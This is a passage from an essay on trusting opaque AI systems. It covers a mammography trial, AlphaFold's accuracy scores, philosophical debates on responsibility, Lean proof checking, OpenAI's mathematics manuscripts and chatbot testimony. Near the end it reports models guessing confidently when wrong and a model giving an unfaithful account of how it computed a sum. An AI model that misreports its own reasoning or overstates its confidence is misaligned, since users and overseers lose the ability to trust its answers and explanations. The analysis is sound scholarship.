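| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse if the upper end of the confidence interval stayed below 1.2, and AI narrowly met this standard. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

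The trial supports the claim that, in this programme, radiologists who used this software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, recalled only slightly more women and let through no more interval cancers than the agreed margin allowed. In Schmidt and Blatt's terms, the researchers measured the reliability of the people and the software together, which is what a hospital needs to know if it wants to copy the arrangement. The trial doesn't show how well the software would do alone, and it didn't measure whether fewer women die. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding out how many would take much longer.

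A doctor can also use the results to estimate one patient's chance of having cancer, if he treats her as a member of a group. Of the women whom radiologists recalled with the help of AI, 338 out of 1,110 had cancer, or about 30%. That is well above the 12.7% in the worked example, mainly because the radiologists cleared most of the healthy women whom software with a specificity of 95% would have flagged. It is still too low for the doctor to believe that a recalled patient has cancer. Of the women who weren't recalled, about 1 in 630 developed an interval cancer. If the doctor knows that his patient has dense breast tissue or a strong family history, these averages may not fit her, and he should adjust his estimate.

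The 76 additional cancers are a difference between two groups, so nobody can know whether a particular woman in the AI group had her cancer found because of the software. Two radiologists working without AI might well have found it too. The trial also cannot show that the mark on her mammogram is a tumour, which requires a biopsy.

The figures come from the version of the software that the Swedish radiologists used and the women they screened. A patient can't tell whether an update or a new scanner has made the figures outdated, so she has to depend on the hospital to keep comparing the software's results with later biopsy results.

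## Scientific results from an opaque system: protein structures and machine-checked proofs

Scientists can often wait before relying on an opaque system's result, whereas a hospital usually has to act on a scan before anyone knows whether the software read it correctly. Scientists can find out how the system's earlier results compared with experiments, or they can check the new result itself. Biologists who use AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, mostly depend on its record. Mathematicians can run a proof through a program that checks every step. In both fields, people can come to believe results without knowing how the system reached them, and philosophers disagree about whether they also need to trust somebody.

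### What AlphaFold predicts and how often it is right

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its shape largely determines what it can do in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids off a gene quickly and cheaply. Working out the shape by experiment may take months or years, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and returns a position for each atom. Google DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had already worked out. AlphaFold's public database covers more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters have determined the structures of a few hundred thousand.

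AlphaFold doesn't come with a theory of why proteins fold as they do. Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, and his colleague Paul Grünke call a process "fundamentally" opaque if no one can know everything about it that is relevant to its results. A neural network as large as AlphaFold's is plausibly opaque in this strong sense.

Biologists believe its predictions largely because of a blind test. Every two years since 1994, as *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023) recounts, research groups have competed to predict structures they haven't seen. The competition is CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers hand out amino-acid sequences, the groups send in predictions, and assessors compare these with structures from experiments. The main score is

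GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their experimental positions once the assessors have laid one structure over the other, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 85. Researchers at CASP regarded 90 as equivalent to the accuracy of an experiment. AlphaFold2 was the first program to get there, as even the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog that is sceptical about AlphaFold, acknowledges. Its median score in 2020 was 92.4.

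A biologist can learn little about a particular protein from a median, so AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT. The score is the network's estimate of how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match those in an experimental structure. DeepMind labels scores above 90 "very high" and scores below 50 "very low". A pLDDT of 94 is a predicted grade for accuracy, not the 94% chance of being right that the forager would take the same number on her app to mean. The score is also local, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even when AlphaFold has put them at the wrong angle to each other. Biologists have to check a separate score for that.

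Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested these scores against X-ray experiments in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many predictions matched the experiments very closely. But among the parts that AlphaFold had scored above 90, about 10% were wrong by more than 2 ångströms, and the typical error was about twice that of a good experimental structure. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because AlphaFold2 does not account for other molecules that attach to a protein and change its shape.

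Whether this is good enough depends on what the biologist will use the prediction for. An error of 2 ångströms hardly matters if she is asking whether an unfamiliar protein resembles a known family of enzymes, but it could ruin the design of a drug meant to fit a pocket in the protein. When designing such a drug, she should treat the prediction as a hypothesis to test.

The AAUP-NC blog cites a survey by Hill and Stein in which only 6% of structural biologists said they "usually or always trust the results" of AlphaFold. The blog counts this against the program, along with the increase in the number of experimental structures biologists are publishing. But a biologist who believes that nine in ten high-confidence regions are accurate, and who still checks the ones her work depends on, could truthfully say she doesn't usually trust the results.

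It is harder to say how far AlphaFold2's record of success extends to untested proteins. Experimenters have tested only a small fraction of its 200 million predictions, and the proteins they managed to crystallise may be easier to predict than the rest. Philosophers have long argued that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) think a version of this argument applies to AlphaFold2, whose success suggests that it accurately represents critical aspects of proteins. If they are right, a biologist has better grounds for expecting success on a new protein than a count of correct predictions alone would provide. Even so, a network could represent the resemblances among known proteins very well and fail on a protein that has no known relatives.

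*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) asks whether the untested predictions are scientific knowledge at all. It sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone aren't scientific knowledge unless they follow from established scientific principles.
- Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

The paper drops the claim about opacity and draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to individuals. But if a community can know something that none of its members could work out alone, much depends on how the members rely on each other.

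### Whether somebody has to answer for the system

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI interferes with the way scientists rely on each other. She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she says is widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific communities. When a geneticist, a chemist and a statistician write a paper together, none of them can check all of it. The geneticist, who may lack the training to check the statistics, has to trust the statistician to follow accepted procedures, report the results honestly and make acceptable choices where the evidence leaves room for judgement. John Hardwig, who started the modern discussion in 1985, concluded that much of what scientists know rests on the trustworthiness of their colleagues.

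This is trust in Baier's demanding sense, since a statistician who invents data betrays his co-authors. It isn't blind, because scientists train each other, document their work and review each other's papers. But the reviewers are people too, so somebody has to trust them to read the papers properly.

Instruments fit this picture as long as someone understands them. A biologist who knows no optics can use a microscope because she trusts the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that AI doesn't fit. She borrows a definition from Paul Humphreys, who called a process essentially opaque to someone who, given their nature, cannot know everything about it that matters to its result. If a system is essentially opaque to its developers, none of them can take full, informed responsibility for what it does. Scientists can only rely on such a system. They can't trust it because it isn't an agent,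 and there is nobody behind it whom they could trust instead.

Koskinen gives the example of a small, psychedelic-looking patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they photographed a scene containing the patch, image classifiers labelled the picture "toaster", whatever else was in it. Developers can guard against the patch now that they know about it, though it still isn't entirely clear why it works. Before the experiment, nobody could have promised that the classifiers had no such weakness.

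She considers two possible solutions. The first, computational reliabilism, describes well how scientists use opaque systems, she says, but doesn't address who is responsible for them. The second treats a scientist and her instrument as a single extended agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the scientist can monitor the instrument, which opacity prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then the scientist can't answer for everything that agent does.

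Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees that scientists have to trust each other. But he thinks people can take responsibility for a tool without fully understanding it, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they can't follow what goes on in his brain. Scientists are opaque even to themselves, since they can't list all the assumptions and influences behind their own judgements. If responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions.

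The example of the child is weaker than it looks. The neighbours know whom to bill for a broken window because the parents are liable, but that liability gives them no reason to believe the boy's story about how it broke. The point about scientists is much stronger. Peters suggests that science has training, checklists and outside scrutiny precisely because minds are opaque, and that developers and independent auditors can put AI systems through something similar.

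Koskinen replied later in 2024, in a response that Peters quotes at length. She said that developers may be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed epistemic responsibility for its outputs. She also said that scientists can publicly provide everything others need to judge whether their conclusions are valid, whatever goes on in their heads. If they have sorted a large set of data, they can state their criteria and explain why they put a particular item where they did. Koskinen thinks an explanation produced afterwards by a second program can't replace such an account, because it leaves researchers unable to check whether the choices made in the sorting were morally and socially acceptable.

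In *Living with Uncertainty*, his second reply, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked for her reasons, she points out the plaques, describes her training and cites her past accuracy. Software could in principle offer all of this. It could highlight parts of the image, and developers could test the highlights by masking those parts, as they could with a mammography heat map. Peters adds that he never thought reliability was enough by itself. He also wants explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful to what the system did. He thinks trust comes in degrees, so research with opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than other research and still deserve enough.

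Peters seems right about full understanding, a standard nobody meets. Koskinen's point about criteria is harder to answer. Suppose a sociologist uses a model to sort ten million social media posts into abusive and harmless ones. Her colleagues may disagree about what counts as abusive. A human coder could tell them what criterion he used, and if they persuaded him that it was wrong, he could sort the posts again. Masking words in a post would show which of them affected the model's classification, but it might not reveal a criterion that anyone could defend or reject. Protein structures raise little of this difficulty, because there is a fact about where the atoms are and an experiment can usually find it.

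### Trusting the people who run the tests

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if there is no one they trust to understand it. They need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers must have tested it adequately.

As with the certifiers of medical software, the people who do the testing are the ones who need to be trusted. A biologist who cites a CASP score trusts the experimenters to have kept their structures secret and the assessors not to have left out the embarrassing cases. She does not need to trust AlphaFold itself. *Foundation models for research* (2025) likewise recommends keeping trust for people and their organisations, and reliance for models, because this makes it clear who is responsible.

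Moving trust from the system to its testers is an improvement because the testers' work isn't opaque. Anyone who has the two sets of atomic positions can repeat the comparison and catch an assessor who cheats. Koskinen wanted an accountable person who understands the relevant process, and many people understand how AlphaFold is tested. Biologists also don't have to rely on any single tester, since other laboratories have compared predictions with their own experiments.

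The testers do promise less than a colleague would. They vouch for a rate of success on a set of proteins, but nobody has vouched for the predicted structure of a bacterial enzyme that no one has crystallised. If that structure is wrong, the biologist who relied on it can't say that anyone betrayed her. Koskinen could fairly point to this gap. Ortmann could answer that the biologist may still believe the prediction as firmly as the record supports. That seems to be all she needs for belief, but it doesn't entitle her to stop checking.

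Duede, another philosopher of science, also accepts that scientists can be justified in thinking deep-learning models are reliable. Unlike Ortmann, he holds that the principles that entitle them to rely on these models are philosophically novel.

### How a program checks a proof

Mathematicians are better placed than biologists in one respect, because a complete proof contains what a competent reader needs to check it. But competent readers are scarce. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems the company gave to one of its models, says that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can do part of this checking. People use it to write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them.

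Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number n is even if there is a number k such that n = k + k. Suppose that a = k + k and b = m + m. To prove that a + b is even, the writer has to supply a number that gives a + b when she adds it to itself. She supplies k + m. She still owes a proof that

(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m),

which holds because the order and grouping of the terms make no difference to a sum. Lean's library already contains proofs of those rules, so she can cite them. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, then goes through the finished proof and confirms that each step applies a rule correctly and that the result is the theorem as she stated it. If she had supplied k + k + m instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

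The check is the same whoever wrote the proof. It doesn't matter whether a language model found the proof on the first attempt or after a thousand failures, or whether the model often makes things up. For this reason, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, treats formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. A formal proof justifies the theorem without explaining how the model found it, just as counting seven rows of eight justifies the answer the schoolboy copied. Peters similarly says that in science generally, the origin of an idea is commonly irrelevant to whether the evidence supports it.

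Users still have to trust the kernel, which could have a bug that lets a false proof through. But the kernel is small enough to inspect closely, and programmers have written independent checkers that can recheck the same proofs. If several checkers are used, a false proof would get through only if they all had the same flaw.

Every proof also starts from unproved axioms. Lean's main library of mathematics uses three beyond its basic logic, including a version of the axiom of choice, and most mathematicians accept them. But anyone writing in Lean can add another axiom, and if it contradicts the rest, every statement can be proved, including 0 = 1. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a careful reader checks that list and also looks for the word "sorry", which writers use in place of a missing proof.

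The hardest thing to check is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and someone who forgets this may prove a theorem about the wrong operation. She may also write conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean can prove that every prime number divisible by 4 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. If a translation error made the conditions of a famous conjecture contradictory in the same way, the formal statement would have a short, valid proof that the kernel would accept.

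Improving the kernel would not help with this, because the kernel has only the formal statement to work with. An expert has to read the definitions, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof, and everyone else depends on that expert. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) draws a similar lesson from remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao. It argues that an answer without steps people can survey is fragile and that somebody very skilled has to check it, so justification is partly social even in mathematics.

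### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published proofs of ten results on problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model had produced the arguments. All ten came with Lean proofs, which Quartz (2026) reported contained no "sorry". OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. This is the kind of commitment Hawley describes, and the model couldn't have made it.

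Formal proofs also help outsiders. The company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) disclaims any standing to judge the results but comments on how OpenAI guarantees them. Experts still had to validate the translation from the informal proofs into code, as Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* pointed out.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger and less carefully checked. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told the website Retraction Watch it had released about half of the results without full verification.

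A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations among other things. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* credits researchers with identifying errors. Lean catches errors like a wrong sign, because the two sides of an equation no longer match.

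The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be higher or lower, because this figure counts only what somebody noticed almost at once, and some of the corrections may have been trivial. Readers can't calculate the model's success rate either. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. In October the company said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. But it published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so a reader can't tell how many of the other attempts produced false proofs rather than correct but dull ones.

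Press reports from the days after the release record no independent confirmation of the most striking claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a new result about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times says that the group had not endorsed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the work, which is not evidence that the proofs are correct.

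Some of the manuscripts may be difficult to confirm. A Russian-language report by 24tv.ua (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. It was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. Lee also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the headline results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence, because one opaque system was evaluating another. The colleague's complaint is more worrying, because people have very little reason to believe a theorem if experts can't follow its proof and Lean hasn't checked it.

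A mathematician can reasonably treat the two groups of manuscripts differently. If a result has a Lean proof, and she has read the formal statement and the list of axioms, she can believe it whatever she thinks of OpenAI. The Association for Human Mathematics has called on mathematicians to stop working with the company, and she could join that boycott without doubting the theorem. Without a Lean proof, she has to read the argument herself or wait until someone she trusts has read it.

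Even a perfect formal proof doesn't show how the system found it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and for now, believing that claim means trusting the company. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

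A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Lean could have certified all of those proofs without revealing that they had already been published.

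### Outputs that nobody can check

Protein structures and proofs are what Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, calls verifiable outputs, because someone can independently establish whether they are right. For example, a biopsy can show whether software correctly identified a mole as cancerous. Robbins also counts moves in a game as verifiable, since winning or losing shows whether they were good. People thought the 37th move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was strange at best, but changed their minds as the game went on. Winning is rather weak evidence about a single move, though, because strong players often win despite bad moves. Robbins mentions protein folding alongside games, but it seems closer to the mole diagnosis, since experimenters can determine a structure without AlphaFold.

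He contrasts these cases with software that picks the best candidate for a job, because nobody can check its answer. Even if the person it chose does well, she may have been a poor candidate who got lucky, or the firm may have turned away someone better. Members of a hiring committee can also reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, so there may be no agreed answer to check against.

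Robbins thinks explanations of verifiable outputs, if accurate, could suggest hypotheses. If an explanation suggested that a program was responding to an unfamiliar feature of moles, dermatologists could test whether that feature was related to cancer. The explanation wouldn't have to be entirely faithful to the program, because the tests would show whether the hypothesis was right. With the job candidates, people disagree about which considerations should guide the choice, and no later test can settle whether the right ones were used.

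Many outputs that could be checked never are. Nobody will crystallise all 200 million proteins whose structures AlphaFold has predicted, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release came without a Lean proof. But experimenters can check a sample of AlphaFold's predictions, which gives biologists some reason to believe the rest. Hiring software that picks the best candidate can't build up a similar record, because nobody can count its correct answers. A firm could count how many of the people it hired stayed for two years, but that would only measure how well the software predicts who will stay. Somebody would still have to argue that staying is what makes a candidate good.

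## A factual answer from a chatbot

A volunteer at a village museum is writing a panel about the old railway station and wants to know when it closed. The county archive is shut for repairs, so she asks a chatbot. It replies that the last passenger train ran on Saturday 12 September 1959, and adds two fluent sentences about falling traffic and a petition that came too late. An archivist could check the date in ten minutes, but the volunteer has no way to check it before the panel goes to the printer tomorrow.

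If the retired stationmaster had given her the date, she could have believed the date and also, in Anscombe's sense, believed him. With a chatbot, it isn't obvious that there is anyone to believe. A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns from huge amounts of text how words tend to go together. But its answer reads just as the stationmaster's would, and she has to decide whether that similarity matters.

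### Evidence about the speaker

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, think that a hearer needs positive reasons to regard testimony as reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an encyclopedia article on the debate, distinguishes global reductionists, who require reasons to think that people's reports are generally reliable, from local reductionists, who require reasons to think that a given speaker is reliable on a given occasion.

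Global reductionism has a circularity problem, since anyone who tries to find out whether people usually tell the truth will end up asking other people. It also treats all testimony alike, though most people are reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics. Local reductionism avoids both problems but seems too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing his directions. Three-year-olds also learn from their parents without a track record to go on.

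Reductionism suits chatbots rather well, because it doesn't require the source to be a person. The worry about lumping topics together is more serious for chatbots, since the same chatbot will answer questions about tax, poetry and branch lines, and the volunteer could learn little about its accuracy on branch lines from an overall figure. The complaint that local reductionism requires too much is weaker here, because researchers can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and mark the answers, whereas nobody keeps records on strangers who give directions.

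Non-reductionists think people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater, such as a reason to doubt the speaker. Thomas Reid supported this view by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, believe each other and sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Extending this reasoning to chatbots would be rash, because people may notice when a neighbour hesitates over a date he is making up, but a chatbot can produce an invented date as fluently as a real one.

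Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the presumptive right, imagines someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It appears to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational for her to believe it. Someone using a chatbot for the first time, with no idea how such systems perform, is more like the finder than the traveller.

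In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she teaches it because it is in the textbooks. Her pupils can apparently come to know it from her, although she doesn't know it herself. If so, a chatbot's lack of beliefs about railway stations doesn't prevent the volunteer from learning the date from it. But the teacher's lesson comes from a good textbook, and the volunteer needs some reason to think the chatbot's answer has an equally good source.

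### Giving one's word

Philosophers who defend the assurance view think reductionists have missed what is special about telling. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) describes a woman who sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't take her word as any reason to believe it, he slights her. If he only overhears her telling somebody else, he can ignore it without slighting anyone. He can also doubt the time without doubting her, for instance because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post.

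Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust. The speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to believe her, and he gains that reason just by recognising her intention, though a defeater can still remove it. In return, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. If someone challenges him, he can send the challenger to her or demand that she back up what she told him.

Moran takes a similar view in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. Defenders of the assurance view hold that the reason a speaker gives a listener to believe them isn't evidence, because assurance has to be deliberate, while a muddy boot print is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it.

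Faulkner gives trust a larger role. According to a review of his book *Knowledge on Trust*, he thinks reductionists assume that speakers are reliable without explaining why speakers commit themselves to telling the truth. He also thinks they over-intellectualise the hearer, who usually trusts the speaker rather than estimating her accuracy. On Faulkner's account, a hearer who visibly depends on a speaker gives her a reason to be truthful, which helps make his trust reasonable.

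None of this applies to a chatbot. If present systems have no intentions, as most of these philosophers assume, then the chatbot did not intend to give the volunteer a reason to believe the date. Her dependence on it gives it no motive to be careful. If a visitor to the exhibition disputes the date, she can't refer him to the chatbot to defend it, because the chatbot has not taken responsibility for it. She could type in the objection herself, but the chatbot might apologize and give a different date.

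A company could vouch for its chatbot's answers, as OpenAI did for its ten mathematical results in August. But OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's answers may contain mistakes, and nobody there has vouched for the claim that a particular station closed in 1959.

A company can be held responsible for its chatbot's answers against its will. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. Air Canada's responsibility for the information did not make it true. So the assurance view could still hold in a modified form, in which a company gives its word for a whole class of answers, but that would be a reason to believe the answers only if the company also did something to make them accurate.

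The volunteer may not have lost much, though. Lackey imagines that a friend tells you the ice-cream shop is open while a stranger, Evelyn, eavesdrops. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Only you received the assurance, yet your belief seems no better justified than hers. Everyone who uses a chatbot is in Evelyn's position. She can't complain to your friend if the shop is shut, but she can still believe it is open if she has good evidence that your friend is reliable.

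### Instrument, witness or neither

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects describing a chatbot as either a witness or an instrument like a fuel gauge. According to philosophical accounts of instruments, a driver can know from the needle that the tank is half full because the petrol causes the needle to move and she can recognise what its position indicates. Freiman thinks these accounts concentrate on whether the instrument and the driver's eyes are reliable and barely address content in sentences, such as a sexist or false statement from a chatbot. Accounts of testimony do address sentences, but they usually assume that the speaker has intentions, is responsible for what she says and is the kind of thing that can be trusted.

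He also considers whether a chatbot's output could be the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training data. He rejects this because those people never intended to testify to what the chatbot would later produce. He argues that treating the chatbot itself as a collective knower would liken it too much to a person and distract from the engineers and companies responsible for it.

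Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Its source is nonhuman, like an instrument, but its content comes in natural language, like testimony. The volunteer's belief fits this category, but that doesn't tell her whether to hold it, because the category includes beliefs from both good and bad chatbots.

A third category may not be necessary. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) argues that beliefs people form from the outputs of machine-learning systems are a kind of instrumental belief, and that some of them are justified. A driver who learns from Google Maps that there is a traffic jam on her usual road is right to take another route. A traveller called a "Dummkopf" by a train conductor can learn from Google Translate that the word means "idiot". The translation is made of words, so instruments can evidently produce linguistic content. Grindrod doubts,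 however, that a dating site's verdict could justify anyone in believing that he has found a good match.

Google Maps uses the positions of phones on the road, so its output changes soon after traffic clears. There may be no comparable connection between the station's closing and the date the chatbot gave the volunteer. The model may have learned the date from a local historian's website, or it may have produced a plausible date for a rural closure. The volunteer can't tell which from the answer, just as a driver couldn't tell if her fuel gauge sometimes showed the level in a typical tank instead of her own. She would be foolish to rely on such a gauge for a long journey.

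Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, doubts that new categories help much. He criticises a later concept of Freiman's, "AI-testimony", which covers outputs that people experience much as they experience human testimony and that no human was directly involved in producing. Suppose a student generates several essays with language models, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student chose the essay, it may fall outside the definition, although it is the sort of case philosophers should be studying. Bell also complains that the hard work would remain even with a perfect definition. The same could be said of technology-based belief.

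He recommends that philosophers treat an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, in the way that a scientist uses a model. They can then apply what they already know about human testifiers without claiming that the system has intentions. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

- The human testifier and the AI system have observable features in common, such as a track record.
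- In the human case, those features produce or ground the property of interest, such as being the better source to rely on.
- No known difference between the two would break that connection in the AI system.

Suppose the volunteer asks two chatbots and gets different dates. If two human experts disagreed, she would look at their past accuracy, their possible biases and whether other experts agreed with them. Bell thinks she can do much the same with chatbots, because these features are evidence of whether a source is likely to be right, even when the source has no intentions.

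This seems right about past accuracy, but agreement is harder to judge. If three historians working separately in the archives all give the same date, their agreement is strong evidence. Three chatbots may have learned the date from the same mistaken web page, in which case the second and third answers add no evidence. Bell's own third condition implies that she should not treat the chatbots' agreement as she would the historians'.

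Bell accepts that his method is less suited to questions about how a system's construction affects its outputs, such as whether it looks up documents before answering. He calls these "hard" questions, and the volunteer faces one. If she treats the chatbot as a witness, she knows to ask about its record, confidence and sources, but she needs measurements to learn how good they are.

### Accuracy, calibration and sources

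OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Many of the questions are as obscure as the volunteer's. The models answered from their training, without searching the web.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
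| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, when it gave an answer | 46% | 24% |

The o4-mini model gave slightly more right answers, but about three in four of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI argues that most tests encourage this kind of guessing, because they score a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", and a guess is sometimes right.

If the volunteer's question is like the ones on the test, she should think the date is more likely wrong than right, whichever of these two models she used. That may be too pessimistic, since the test was deliberately built from questions that earlier models found difficult. A wrong date might also be off by only a week. She might reasonably be more confident that the station closed in the late 1950s than that it closed on 12 September 1959, although the test doesn't measure how far off the wrong answers were.

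She would be better off if the chatbot gave a well-calibrated confidence level with each answer. Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in their answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions. GPT-4o got about 3% of them right, and its calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was around 90 percentage points. The researchers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, so the models were bound to look overconfident. Still, a model that could recognise a question beyond its abilities would have reported low confidence.

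Most chatbots don't state their confidence in an answer as a percentage, so users have to judge it from the wording. In March 2025 Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

Users don't correct for this. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, so the models contained useful information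 about uncertainty that their usual prose left out. The volunteer's two extra sentences about traffic and the petition may have made the date more convincing without making it more likely to be correct.

A source she can open would help more. If the chatbot links to a scanned newspaper from 1959 that reports the last train, she can read the report and doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's accuracy. Grindrod similarly argues that when someone believes what a person has written on a web page, the belief comes from testimony, even if a search engine's algorithm found the page.

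But links can be faulty too. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of the 200 citations from the chatbot Grok 3 led to error pages. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious problems with sourcing in 31% and major problems with accuracy in 20%. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, so a link doesn't help the volunteer until she has opened it and read the page.

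Companies have released many newer models since these studies, so the figures don't show how often a newer chatbot is wrong. Error rates can depend heavily on the version, since two models from the same company gave similar numbers of right answers but very different numbers of wrong ones.

### Asking the chatbot how it knows

The volunteer could also ask the chatbot how it arrived at the date. It will probably give her an explanation, but that explanation is another output of the same system and may not describe what produced the answer.

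*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways approximated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the one.

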